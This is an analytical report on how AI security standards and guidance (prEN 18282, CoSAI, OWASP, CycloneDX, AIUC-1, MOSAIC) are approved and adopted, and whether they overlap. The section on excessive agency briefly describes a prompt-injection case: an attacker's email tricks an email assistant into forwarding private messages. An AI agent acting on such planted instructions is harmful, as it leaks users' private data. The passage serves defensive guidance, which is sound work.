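The enquiry result matters because of an emergency measure that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025. Normally, a committee revises a draft after the enquiry, and national members then hold a final vote. For the AI Act standards, CEN and CENELEC can skip that vote if the enquiry is positive and leave any comments for the next version. If prEN 18282 passed and they skipped the vote, the comments from the Exchange's seventeen reviewers would not affect the first edition. They are more likely to affect it if the draft failed.

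prEN 18282 could fail its enquiry and still meet its planned publication date. An earlier standard for the AI Act, on quality management, failed its enquiry in January 2026. Too few countries voted for it, those countries held too small a share of the population, and it drew 1,288 comments. Its editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the working group planned a five-day meeting in London in March to hear objections to those answers. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the two bodies approved the standard in June. If prEN 18282 failed in July and took as long to repair, it would be ready around December.

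It then needs two more decisions to gain its legal effect:

1. CEN and CENELEC must approve and publish the standard. Their members then have to adopt it as a national standard without changes.
2. The European Commission must cite it in the Official Journal. Only then do companies that follow it get the presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers.

To avoid a late refusal, the Commission promised to check before the public enquiry whether each of these drafts was eligible for harmonisation, ETUC reported in December 2025. This makes citation more likely but can't guarantee it, because a later revision could still introduce problems.

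### The OASIS ladder

CoSAI has another way into formal standards through its host, OASIS. A document that completes OASIS's own series of approvals can go on to an organisation such as ISO, so CoSAI wouldn't have to hand its text to another committee paragraph by paragraph, as the AI Exchange does.

| Step | What it needs | Shortest period |
|---|---|---|
| Project specification draft | Approval by CoSAI's governing board | 14 days' notice |
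| Project specification | Special majority of the board | 14 days' notice and a 7-day ballot |
| Candidate OASIS Standard | Three statements of use and another special majority | 7-day ballot |
| OASIS Standard | Public review, then approval by OASIS's members | 60 days, then 14 days |
| Submission to ISO or another organisation | An approved OASIS Standard and compliance with OASIS's liaison policy | Depends on the other organisation |

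A special majority requires at least two-thirds of all voting members to vote yes and no more than a quarter to vote no. If 40 sponsors and the technical committee's representative all had votes, CoSAI would need 28 in favour, and 11 members could block the document even if the other 30 supported it. At least two sponsors must also have seats on the board, so one company can't push its own specification through an otherwise empty project.

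A statement of use is an organisation's declaration that it has successfully used or implemented the specification. The rule requires only three statements, but they show that someone has tried the specification. A formal committee could approve prEN 18282 without such evidence.

The shortest periods in the table add up to 116 days. In practice, the process would take longer, because finding three users takes time and OASIS's staff can spend up to 15 days checking a submission before the public review. A group that wants to change the text after that review must withdraw it and produce a new working draft. This encourages the group to look for mistakes early, but also tempts it to dismiss useful comments that arrive late.

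OASIS's instructions for its technical committees describe the last vote as a 14-day ballot of all members, while the OASIS Open rules for projects like CoSAI call it a "call for consent", which normally passes unless members object.

It's unclear whether any CoSAI document has begun the process of becoming a formal standard. CoSAI mostly produces papers and tools, and a paper on how to prepare defenders for AI attacks would be a poor candidate because nobody can implement it precisely. A format for recording where an AI model came from would be more suitable, but it would have to fall within CoSAI's original scope, which the board may narrow or clarify but can't expand.

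An OASIS Standard would keep CoSAI's patent promises and most of its wording, but it wouldn't give European companies a presumption of conformity. Only a European standard that the Commission has cited can do that, so a European standards organisation would also have to adopt CoSAI's text for it to have the same legal effect as prEN 18282.

### CycloneDX at Ecma

OWASP has already done something similar with CycloneDX, a format for listing the components in a piece of software. With such a list, a company can check within minutes whether it runs a library just found to be unsafe. OWASP's volunteers took the format to Ecma International, an industry association that publishes the standard for JavaScript. Ecma is a consortium, so its standards don't have the legal status of a harmonised European standard, but it has a recognised process and can submit its work to ISO.

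| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | Volunteers release CycloneDX 1.0 |
| December 2023 | Ecma creates a committee, TC54, for this work |
| April 2024 | OWASP releases CycloneDX 1.6 |
| June 2024 | Ecma adopts version 1.6 as the standard ECMA-424 |

Ecma adopted the standard about six months after creating the committee, while ISO/IEC 27090 took four years. But the format had reached version 1.0 more than six years before Ecma adopted it. Programmers had tested it in real software before Ecma became involved, and the committee could start from a nearly finished specification. ISO's experts had to agree on what belonged in a guide to a subject that changed every few months.

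CycloneDX also gave up less than the AI Exchange did. Ecma publishes its standards for free, the format kept its name, and OWASP's volunteers continued to develop it. Steve Springett, who leads CycloneDX, chaired the Ecma committee, so the people who knew the format best stayed in charge of it.

The GenAI Security Project could try the same route with its Agent Control Standard, because others can test a specification by building software from it. A threat guide is harder to transfer unchanged, because national experts will want to rewrite its advice and a law may already prescribe the headings.

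## What makes organisations adopt a specification?

A standard has effects only through adoption, which means its use in products, operations, contracts, audits or law. A company can buy ISO/IEC 27090 and change nothing. Adoption comes in degrees, and the figures that standards bodies often announce usually measure the lowest degree.

### A ladder of adoption

| Rung | What has happened | Good evidence |
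|---|---|---|
| Awareness | People know the document exists | A survey that asks a broad sample whether they have heard of it |
| Citation | A contract, law or other standard refers to it | The text that refers to it, with the edition |
| Tool support | Software can apply it or check for it | A released product that someone has tested |
| Implementation | An organisation has changed what it does | Changed code or settings, and the share of systems they cover |
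| Independently checked conformance | An outsider has tested the organisation or product | A report that names the systems, the tests and who paid |

A document can reach the stages of adoption out of order. For example, a developer can implement a signing specification without having heard of it if a website signs every AI model that people upload. Guidance can't reach the highest stage unless someone turns its advice into a test.

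The OWASP GenAI Security Project counted 10,000 downloads of its 2026 Top 10 in 48 hours, which is evidence only of awareness. A download by a student counts the same as one by a vendor's marketing team or a bank's head of security, and repeat downloads by the same person also count. The figure may not even show that the list reached anyone new, since a third of the project's 30,000 LinkedIn members could account for all of it.

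Citations of OWASP's list are easy to find, but some are out of date. TechInformed, reporting on a 2026 survey, listed "insecure output handling" among OWASP's risks, although the 2025 edition had renamed it "improper output handling".

The project could look for implementation by asking people, six months after they downloaded the list, what they had changed because of it. If 500 replied and 50 of them could name a change, then at that rate the 10,000 downloads might have led to as many as 1,000 changes. The true number would probably be lower, because people who made a change are more likely to reply.

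### When does it pay to adopt?

A standard often becomes more useful as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. Suppose a company is considering a common format for AI agents' logs. The format is worth 2 units to the company alone, because its engineers can investigate problems faster. It is worth up to 10 more if other companies adopt it, since the company could then read its suppliers' logs and choose from more monitoring tools. Switching costs 5. If *s* is the share of other companies that have adopted:

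net gain = 2 + 10*s* − 5

| Share of others that have adopted | Net gain from adopting |
|---|---|
| 0% | −3 |
| 20% | −1 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 100% | 7 |

A company benefits from adopting the format only once 30% of the others have. Every company would gain 7 if all of them switched, but the first to switch loses 3, so adoption may never start. Unlike a free rider, a company that stays out gets none of the benefit. Once adoption passes 30%, it keeps growing without further help.

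Outsiders can lower the threshold in several ways:

| Change | New calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 10*s* − 5 | 30% |
| A free tool cuts the cost from 5 to 3.5 | 2 + 10*s* − 3.5 | 15% |
| A large buyer gives adopters business worth 2 | 4 + 10*s* − 5 | 10% |
| A law costs non-adopters 3 in expected penalties | 5 + 10*s* − 5 | 0% |

The free tool and the large buyer together would make adoption worthwhile from the start. A buyer can also push the market past the threshold directly. If it forces 20% of all companies to adopt and the free tool exists, the rest will follow, because the threshold with the tool is 15%. Without the tool, the rest will wait, and the buyer will have burdened its suppliers for little benefit.

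Real companies have different costs, so some wait for more adopters than others do. In a group of ten, one might adopt alone, another once one company has adopted, another once two have, and so on until all ten adopt. But if the company waiting for one adopter waits for two instead, adoption stops at a single company, even though the group as a whole is almost as keen as before. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this pattern in 1978 using the example of a riot, and *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (2012) cites that work. A standards body might therefore do better to persuade one hesitant company than to publicise the standard to everyone.

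A specification is also easier to adopt if few companies have to act together. *Quantifying Deployability & Evolvability of Future Internet Architectures via Economic Models* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2018) uses game theory to explain why internet providers rarely deploy new network designs. One of the main factors in its model is the number of providers critical to a design.

### What successful internet protocols had in common

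The IETF has decades of experience with both adopted and ignored standards. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared eight case studies of protocols (the rules by which computers exchange data) and similar technologies. They counted a protocol as successful if it met its original goals and was widely used.

Most importantly, the protocol had to meet a real need, with benefits that outweighed its drawbacks, and early adopters had to gain something even if no one else adopted it. Network address translation, which lets many devices share one internet address, met both conditions. A household could install it without asking its internet provider or anyone else.

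Multicast was meant to save capacity by sending one copy of a video stream to many viewers across different networks. It failed because every router along the way had to support it. Network operators also had to pay for much of the change, while the benefits went mainly to the applications. Thaler and Aboba found that protocols succeed most easily when the people who do the work also benefit.

When competing protocols were about equally useful and easy to deploy, the one with free code and an open specification often won. IPv4, which still carries much of the internet's traffic, beat a Novell protocol that was arguably better designed. A US government research agency had paid for a version of IPv4 that anyone could copy. WAP, an early system for browsing the web on mobile phones, had closed specifications, patent royalties and a $27,000 entrance fee, and it failed. CoSAI's highest dues exceed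 that fee, but contributors don't have to pay them.

Good technical design and an open maintenance process, both of which volunteer bodies tend to be proud of, had little effect on a specification's initial success but became more important later.

This evidence is limited because Thaler and Aboba already knew which protocols had succeeded when they chose the cases and judged the factors. They also warn that some failed designs had several of the success factors, and that it can take five to ten years to tell whether a protocol has failed. The Top 10 for LLM Applications is only three years old, so it may be too early to judge.

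### Can anyone predict which standards people will use?

*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan et al., 2021) tested a much larger set of possible factors. It started with an earlier team's expert judgements of whether 251 RFCs (the IETF's numbered documents) from 1983 to 2011 had become widely used. Detailed records existed for 155 of them.

The researchers collected 177 features of each RFC's text, its authors and the emails about it. That was too many for 155 documents, so they kept only the most useful. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts documents through a series of simple questions, to predict which RFCs people had deployed. They tested the method by leaving out each document in turn, training the model on the other 154 and checking its prediction for the one left out.

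Two scores summarise the results:

| Method | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict success for every RFC | 0.500 | 0.724 |
| The earlier team's features | 0.620 | 0.690 |
| Decision tree with the new features | 0.838 | 0.822 |

An AUC of 0.838 means that if one deployed and one undeployed RFC are picked at random, the model rates the deployed one higher about 84% of the time. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model found. The model's F1 of 0.822 is less impressive than it sounds, because more than half of the documents succeeded and predicting success every time would score 0.724.

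RFCs were more likely to succeed if they replaced an earlier version of a standard, added value to other protocols or had no established competitor. They also did better if only the two communicating computers had to change, and worse if the whole internet might have to change. RFCs with more formal requirements per page tended to do better too.

Neither the time an RFC took to publish nor its number of drafts had a statistically significant effect on adoption. That is reassuring, since the average time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. Having an author from Cisco, Huawei or Ericsson had no significant effect either. This study therefore gives little reason to expect a famous sponsor to make a standards body's work more widely used, though one may help it recruit people.

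The individual factors are less certain than the model's overall accuracy. The researchers tested 48 factors, and 14 passed a lenient threshold that about five would pass by chance. One of the strongest, citations from other RFCs, is measured over the year after publication, so a group can't use it to decide what to write. The model's accuracy may also be somewhat too high, because it is easy to find a few features that happen to fit 155 documents.

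### How does security guidance differ?

Guidance is well suited to gradual deployment because a company can stop its AI agent from deleting databases without asking anyone else to change anything. The network effect is therefore probably much smaller than in the log format example, where it was worth up to 10 units. Shared names for attacks still become more useful as more people learn them, but the guidance works without them.

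It is harder to show that guidance meets a need than to show that a protocol does. Someone who installs a protocol can see whether data arrives, but someone who restricts an AI agent sees nothing if the restriction works. If a restriction halved the yearly chance of a serious incident from 4% to 2%, a company would have one every 50 years on average instead of every 25, so it could learn almost nothing from its own experience about whether the restriction worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, researchers would need about 1,100 companies with the restriction and 1,100 without.

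The benefits also often go to someone other than the organisation that pays. If an agent leaks a hospital's patient records, the patients suffer, but the company that built the agent would have had to pay for better controls. Contracts, certificates and insurance can give that company a more visible reason to act.

### Free code and automatic signing

OpenSSF's work on signing AI models shows how free code can get a specification into use. A model's publisher computes a short fingerprint of the files and signs it with a secret key. Users can then check who signed the model and whether the files have changed since. This can reveal tampering after publication, but not whether the publisher trained the model on poisoned data.

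*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free code library and command-line tool in April 2025. The tool works with models of any format and size and with several kinds of key, so publishers don't have to change how they store models. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the written specification.

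NVIDIA started even earlier, and has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Two of the project's leaders worked at NVIDIA, so the company helped design something it was ready to use. This is good evidence that one large publisher has implemented the specification, but other publishers may not have the same need.

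Making signing automatic could bring in publishers who would never look for a signing tool. OpenSSF reports that Google's engineers worked with Kaggle, a website where people share models, on a prototype that signs each model during the normal upload. If 1,000 people each upload one model and 5% would sign by hand, automatic signing raises the number of signed models from 50 to 1,000. In the threshold model, automatic signing reduces the effort of adoption almost to zero.

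But a signature protects nobody until someone checks it, so a count of signed models measures only part of adoption. If few models are signed, users have little reason to check, and without those checks publishers have little reason to sign. Automatic signing solves this problem for publishers. The software that loads models could solve it for users by checking every signature and warning them when one is missing or wrong. Coalition for Secure AI (2026) also treats publishers and users separately in its paper on signing, and sets out levels of maturity for adoption.

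### Contracts and the payment-card rules

The original OWASP Top 10, the list for web applications, got its biggest push from Visa, Mastercard and other card companies through the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Businesses that handle card payments have to follow this standard. The card companies enforce it through their contracts with banks, which pass the duty on to shops. A shop that ignores the rules may face penalties or lose the ability to take cards.

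Version 1.1 of PCI DSS, from 2006, required these businesses to develop web applications according to secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's. It also named ten kinds of flaw to prevent, which closely matched OWASP's 2004 list. OWASP's list was still guidance, but businesses now had a commercial reason to act on it, and the consequences of ignoring it were much easier to see than the benefit of preventing an attack.

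A contract can also keep an outdated list in force. OWASP revised its Top 10 in 2007, but the card rules kept the earlier list until late 2008. A delay like that would matter more in AI security, where excessive agency rose from sixth to third in a single edition. The contracts also don't prove that merchants fixed their code. Large merchants need a formal assessment, but many small ones assess themselves by questionnaire.

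No industry with comparable power seems to have made the Top 10 for LLM Applications compulsory, but individual buyers do ask their suppliers about AI. Bromiley (2026) reports in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* that 69% of organisations assessed outside suppliers on AI specifically, up from 57% a year earlier. Yet 47% of the same group trusted suppliers to manage their own AI risks without an audit, up from 27%. Bromiley concludes that many of the assessments must be form-filling. That is plausible, although some companies may audit their riskiest suppliers and trust the rest.

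A contract clause such as "The supplier follows the OWASP Top 10" is almost impossible to check. A buyer would learn more by requiring the supplier to run an agreed set of prompt injection attacks before each release and share the results.

### Certification and insurance

AIUC-1 is an attempt to turn this kind of guidance into something an auditor can check. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 as a certification for AI agents. Its more than 50 controls correspond to threats in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications and in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. After the annual audit, AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

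Certification becomes more attractive if it makes insurance cheaper or easier to get. Suppose a company has a 4% chance each year of losing $2 million because of its agent, an expected loss of $80,000. If an insurer believes certified agents cause half as many losses, it can cut the premium by $40,000. A $30,000 certificate then pays for itself, even if no customer asks for it. But an insurer with too little data to trust the certificate might offer a discount of only $10,000, and the company would need another reason to get certified.

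AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand" and that insurers can often make companies take particular steps. In an early case, the AI voice company ElevenLabs said its AIUC-1 certification allowed leading insurers to cover its agents (Insurtech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). This was good publicity for ElevenLabs, but it doesn't show whether the tests reduced the number of incidents.

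The main objection is that AIUC does too many of the jobs itself. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI systems, divides the work among more organisations. Sensiba, an auditor for both schemes, notes that the US accreditation body ANAB approved its first ISO 42001 certifier in September 2024.

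| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
| Approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies such as ANAB | AIUC |
| Collects the evidence | Certification company | Approved auditor |
| Tests how the agent behaves | Outside the standard's scope | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | Certification company | AIUC |
| Sells related insurance | No role | AIUC |

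AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because their insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed. This is a better safeguard than the rating agencies had, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. Schellman, the first approved auditor, says AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE.

*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' association, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used kind of audit report on service providers. Its involvement could make buyers more familiar with AI audits, although AIUC still has a financial interest.

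Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so vendors choose what to certify and which auditor to hire. A vendor could certify a cautious customer-service agent and then sell a version that can issue refunds. Buyers should check that the certificate covers the model, tools and data they will use.

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI starts with self-assessment, a weaker but cheaper form of assurance. It builds on a public registry that the alliance has run for cloud companies since 2011. A company can publish its own assessment against the AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 control objectives in 18 areas according to *OWASP, NIST, and CSA on AI Coding Tool Security*. A higher level requires outside certification. A self-assessment shows only that a company claims to have implemented the controls, but publishing it gives customers a claim they can challenge. Self-assessment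 is also more realistic for a ten-person start-up than a full audit.

### Governments as funders, customers and regulators

Governments can lower the threshold for adoption without forcing anyone to adopt a standard. American funding for IPv4 paid for free code, which others then chose to use. Japan created financial incentives for companies to implement and deploy IPv6, IPv4's successor. Thaler and Aboba list such incentives, along with government mandates for particular kinds of encryption, among ways to overcome a slow start, but warn that none guarantees success.

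A government can also adopt a standard for its own systems. If an agency publishes the tests it uses when buying AI agents, other customers can copy them, and a supplier that passes once can offer the same evidence to a bank. A legal duty is an even stronger incentive, and harmonised standards give European companies a reason to use a particular standard even when the law doesn't require it.

So far, organisations seem to govern their use of AI more to manage their own risks than to comply with the law. In the SANS survey, 43% named internal risk management as the primary driver, compared with 24% for regulation and 24% for board concern. Internal programmes can begin before a law exists, but Bromiley warns that they are also easier to drop when something else becomes urgent.

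### How many organisations use AI security frameworks?

The available surveys suggest that many organisations refer to a framework but far fewer carry out the work it recommends. Tenable's *How Complexity and Weak AI Security Put Cloud Environments at Risk* (2025) describes the largest, a survey of 1,025 respondents by the Cloud Security Alliance and Tenable, the security company that commissioned it. Campus Technology's *Hybrid and AI Expansion Outpacing Cloud Security* (2025) reports that more than half of organisations relied on frameworks such as the EU AI Act or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but only 26% ran security tests designed for AI.

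Other surveys asked about different stages of adoption. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) reports a survey, commissioned by Google, of organisations' main worries about AI. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu on how organisations secure AI.

| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance and Tenable, September 2025 | 1,025 | Tenable | 26% test AI security; 22% classify and encrypt AI data |
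| Cloud Security Alliance and Google, December 2025 | 300 | Google | 52% name data exposure as their top concern; 10% name data poisoning |
| SANS, July 2026 | 536 practitioners and 57 leaders | Backslash | 36% of practitioners report a formal AI risk programme |
| Yu and Zeltser, September 2026 | Over 300 | Run by the two researchers | Existing general-purpose tools are the most common defence |

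A Gartner survey comes closer to measuring the use of frameworks. It found in March 2025 that 27% of chief information security officers had mapped their AI controls to established security frameworks, according to the SANS Institute. Mapping takes more effort than saying one relies on a framework, which may explain why the figure is about half of Tenable's. A Check Point survey from 2026 found that 17% of organisations had widely deployed controls that act while an AI application runs, such as output filters. More than half had no formal security testing for generative AI or tested it only occasionally.

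None of these percentages shows how many organisations use the OWASP Top 10 or CoSAI's papers. In the SANS survey, 54% of practitioners thought there were no established frameworks for AI audits, compared with 52% a year earlier. ISO/IEC 42001 was already available for certification, so some of these practitioners may not have known about it, or may not have thought it suited their systems, and either would be a problem for the bodies that write such documents.

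The sponsors sell security products, so they benefit from results that make companies look unprepared. The samples may also be unrepresentative, because people with little interest in AI security are less likely to answer. Small differences could easily be due to chance, such as the rise from 35% to 36% in a year in the share of practitioners with a formal programme.

Half of leaders reported a formal programme, 14 points more than practitioners. With only 57 leaders, that gap is barely large enough to rule out chance, and the two groups didn't necessarily work for the same organisations, so it may not be the real difference in perception that Bromiley calls it. In addition, 44% of leaders said their organisations were still in the early stages of writing AI policies, so "formal programme" may not mean much.

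### Does adoption improve security?

Companies can widely adopt a security standard and still be insecure. WEP, an early way to encrypt Wi-Fi, spread because it was easy to switch on and there was no alternative. Its encryption was badly flawed, so millions of people had less protection than they thought, though the wider Wi-Fi standard was flexible enough for engineers to add better encryption later. Thaler and Aboba cite WEP as an example of usefulness and easy deployment mattering more than good design.

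A sound standard can also fail if companies care more about the certificate than the protection. One respondent to the SANS survey said their job was to "provide advice for leadership to ignore". Suppose an auditor asks whether a company has a policy on AI agents' permissions. Writing the policy takes an afternoon, while removing unnecessary permissions from 200 agents might take months. If the auditor accepts the document, the company has little reason to remove the permissions.

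A company can also meet every requirement of a standard and miss the main threat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined whether widely used security standards suit the data centres that train the most advanced models. The standards were mostly written for ordinary company networks, where security tools can inspect traffic as it enters and leaves. In a training cluster, huge amounts of data move between chips inside the network, often too fast to inspect. The standards also give too little attention to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has a usable copy of the model, and this could happen at a company that has passed its audits.

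The foundation thinks companies should keep these standards, since many of their controls are still essential. It recommends starting with NIST's strictest general set of controls and adding an overlay, a list of changes for a particular kind of system. This seems sensible, because data centres still need locks, passwords and software updates, and their auditors already know how to check them.

Tenable and the Cloud Security Alliance disagree about how much of AI security is new. Tenable argues that security teams worry too much about unusual attacks and should apply what they already know about cloud systems and identities. The main causes of AI-related breaches in its survey included software vulnerabilities (21%), insiders (18%) and badly configured cloud settings (16%). But flaws in AI models came second at 19%, which weakens its argument. The Cloud Security Alliance concluded from the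 survey Google commissioned that many organisations treat AI as an extension of their existing rules and overlook new threats. Both could be right about different companies. A firm that uses a chatbot to summarise public documents mostly needs ordinary security, while one whose agents can spend money needs more.

Lack of time is a simpler obstacle. In a 2026 study that OpenSSF supported, 58% of software teams shipped code faster than security reviewers could check it. A longer checklist won't help those teams much unless a tool can run some of the checks.

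Nobody has yet shown that adopting AI security guidance reduces incidents. Simply comparing companies that adopt it with those that don't would be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to adopt the guidance and less likely to have incidents anyway. A large buyer could run a fairer test by requiring half of its suppliers, chosen at random, to meet a specification a year before the others. Few buyers have the thousands of suppliers needed to detect a small effect on serious incidents, but they could measure something more common, such as how many prompt injection attacks succeed in a test the suppliers haven't seen.

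## What happens when several bodies write overlapping guidance?

A company that decides to follow guidance on AI agents has to choose among several bodies. Zenity, which sells security for agents, mapped 18 AI security initiatives in *Coalition Chaos* and found that seven were working on agents: OWASP, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST, the benchmarking group MLCommons, the Open Secure AI Alliance and a Chinese state committee.

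### One risk, four descriptions

If an assistant that summarises a user's email can also send and delete messages, an attacker's email could trick it into forwarding private ones. OWASP covers this risk in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, and CoSAI covers it in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's guide has almost the same title as CoSAI's, *Agentic AI Identity and Access Management*. NIST's version is a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

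| Body | Term | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Excessive agency | Remove functions and permissions the agent doesn't need; have a person approve high-impact actions |
| CoSAI | Over-permissioning | Replace permanent access with short-lived credentials for one task |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Fine-grained, context-aware access control | Issue credentials only when the agent needs them |
| NIST | Least privilege | None yet; the draft is a list of questions |

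OWASP and CoSAI use terms for the fault, the Cloud Security Alliance uses a term for a remedy, and NIST uses a term for the goal, so an engineer who searches for one term could easily miss the other three documents.

The advice is mostly compatible, but the requirements differ. For the email assistant, OWASP recommends a tool that can only read mail, a read-only login, and having the user press "send". It sets no time limit on access, so the assistant could keep access to every message for months. When an agent reads sensitive data, CoSAI wants its credentials to expire after the task. A company could therefore follow OWASP's advice without meeting CoSAI's.

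CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance give different advice on identity systems. CoSAI wants companies to keep the systems they have, including OAuth, a protocol that lets one application act in another for a user. The alliance explains OAuth's shortcomings and recommends decentralised cryptographic designs. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since CoSAI also lists decentralised identifiers as an option, but it could change which product a company buys.

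NIST's main question, and the hardest, is how to give an agent only the access it needs (least privilege) when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed" (Booth et al.). CoSAI's partial answer is to keep re-evaluating permissions as the agent's task and behaviour change. NIST has since started a series of posts on agent identity, the second of which was Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. It also has a separate project to adapt its general security controls to agents.

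CoSAI published its paper outside OASIS's standards track, so nobody can formally conform to it and OASIS's patent provisions don't apply. The paper uses "MUST" and "SHOULD" in capitals, as a specification would, which makes it look more binding than it is.

### Why do the bodies multiply?

A few volunteers with a public repository and a chat channel can start a standards body within a day, and open licences let them reuse much of what others have written.

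Sponsors also gain from being visible in several standards bodies. When Zenity joined CoSAI's board, it described a "standards credibility stack" that gives a vendor's guidance weight with customers. A vendor that thinks this way has a reason to join every respected body and to help start new ones, where it can be a founder rather than one of dozens of members.

Different readers need different documents too. A developer may want ten risks on a few pages, while an identity specialist needs to know what to put in an access token. A guest on OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* podcast justified creating another forum, CoSAI, by saying that OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and others were doing good work on particular aspects of AI security. This is a fair reason to start a body with a broad view, but the other bodies can then broaden their own work, as several did with agents.

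### How does forum shopping work?

A company with a draft standard can also take it to the body most likely to approve it, which is called forum shopping. If every company chose the most lenient body, standards would get worse. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) showed that companies don't always do so because approval from a body that approves everything doesn't convince anyone that a standard is good.

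1. A company wants customers to adopt its draft. Customers can see some of the draft's value but can't judge its hidden quality.
2. The company chooses a body, which examines the draft and learns its hidden quality. Some bodies care more about the company's profit than others do, so they accept weaker drafts.
3. Customers know how lenient the body is. They adopt an approved draft only if they expect to gain from it on average.
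4. The company therefore picks the most lenient body whose approval will still convince customers. It can also make a concession, such as free use of a patent, so that customers need less convincing.

Suppose hidden quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to 10, and customers adopt if visible value plus expected hidden quality is at least zero.

| Visible value | Lowest hidden quality the body can accept | Chance of approval |
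|---|---|---|
| −2 | −6 | 80% |
| −4 | −2 | 60% |
| −4, plus a concession worth 1 | −4 | 70% |

With a visible value of −4, customers need approved drafts to have an average hidden quality of 4. The body must therefore reject any draft with a hidden quality below −2, because 4 is halfway between −2 and 10. The concession is worth making if it costs the company 10% of its profit, since a 70% chance of 90 is better than a 60% chance of 100, but not if it costs 20%.

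The model predicts that companies with attractive drafts will go to lenient bodies and concede little, while those with weaker drafts will have to go to stricter bodies and concede more. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole later compared the rules of real standards organisations and found that, as predicted, those friendlier to sponsors asked for fewer concessions.

Step 3 is the weak point for AI security, because few buyers can know how strict a six-month-old body is. A lenient body's approval may therefore count for as much as a strict one's, and forum shopping could then do more harm than the model predicts. It's hard to tell whether forum shopping has happened yet. Cisco gave its coding rules to CoSAI, for example, but it helped found CoSAI and may simply have preferred to work with people it knew.

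### Is the rivalry useful?

Rivalry can give users guidance sooner. CoSAI approved its agent paper on 20 March 2026, while NIST was still collecting comments on its questions. A company deploying agents that spring could start with CoSAI's paper and switch if someone else published better advice. Rivalry also lets groups try different approaches. Zenity suggests that governments could later build on what industry groups have tried in practice, although someone would have to compare the results first.

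Part of the burden of this overlap falls on volunteers. If seven groups each spend 1,000 hours on guidance about agents and half of that time goes to the same material, together they spend 3,500 hours on what one group could have written in 500. The groups probably also ask the same few experts to review several versions.

Overlapping guidance can confuse adopters. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. CX Today's *AI Cybersecurity Needs Collective Defense, But Multiplying Alliances Risk Confusing Enterprise Buyers* describes a similar problem of "choice overload". Zenity also found two organisations that both call themselves the AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about threats.

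Nobody seems to have measured the harm from overlapping guidance. SANS supported its case with a survey in which 27% of organisations linked breaches to gaps in their teams' skills, but people can lack skills even when all the guidance agrees.

Competition between standards bodies is probably worthwhile for advice, but much less so for anything that computers must exchange. A company can read two explanations of least privilege and combine them, but two incompatible formats for an agent's credentials would need translation software, and network effects would make either format hard to replace later. Agent identity is therefore a good place for these bodies to start coordinating.

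### MOSAIC

MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination, began on 21 April 2026 at the AI Security Policy Forum, an invitation-only meeting that the OWASP AI Exchange organised and SANS co-hosted. MOSAIC's website lists the location as Washington, while SANS lists nearby Arlington. Shoshana Cox of the Exchange had the idea of bringing everyone together in person, and Rob van der Veer led the session.

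The MOSAIC website lists eight founding participants: the two OWASP projects, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST, the SANS Institute, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

Journalists, academics, officials and people from the International Telecommunication Union and the Aspen Institute also attended and helped choose priorities. In one afternoon the group agreed on the name, chose GitHub as the place to communicate, and decided to coordinate lightly so that every participant would stay independent.

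Independence made it easy to join because nobody had to give anything up, but it also lets members keep duplicating work. Eight days later, the Cloud Security Alliance announced acquisitions in agentic AI and a new initiative on catastrophic risk. The founders also described MOSAIC's purpose slightly differently. Van der Veer said it was "not to build another framework", while CIS said MOSAIC would publish "clear, practical best practices".

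MOSAIC is an effort to reduce duplication. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, an email to OWASP's board on 7 May, van der Veer (2026) said that at worst it would produce a map of initiatives in a standard format and a few issues to align on, with few participants. At best, he said, it would help the field speak with "one voice". He asked the board to speed up approval of the repository because he didn't want "any of the other organisations starting GitHub repos as an alternative".

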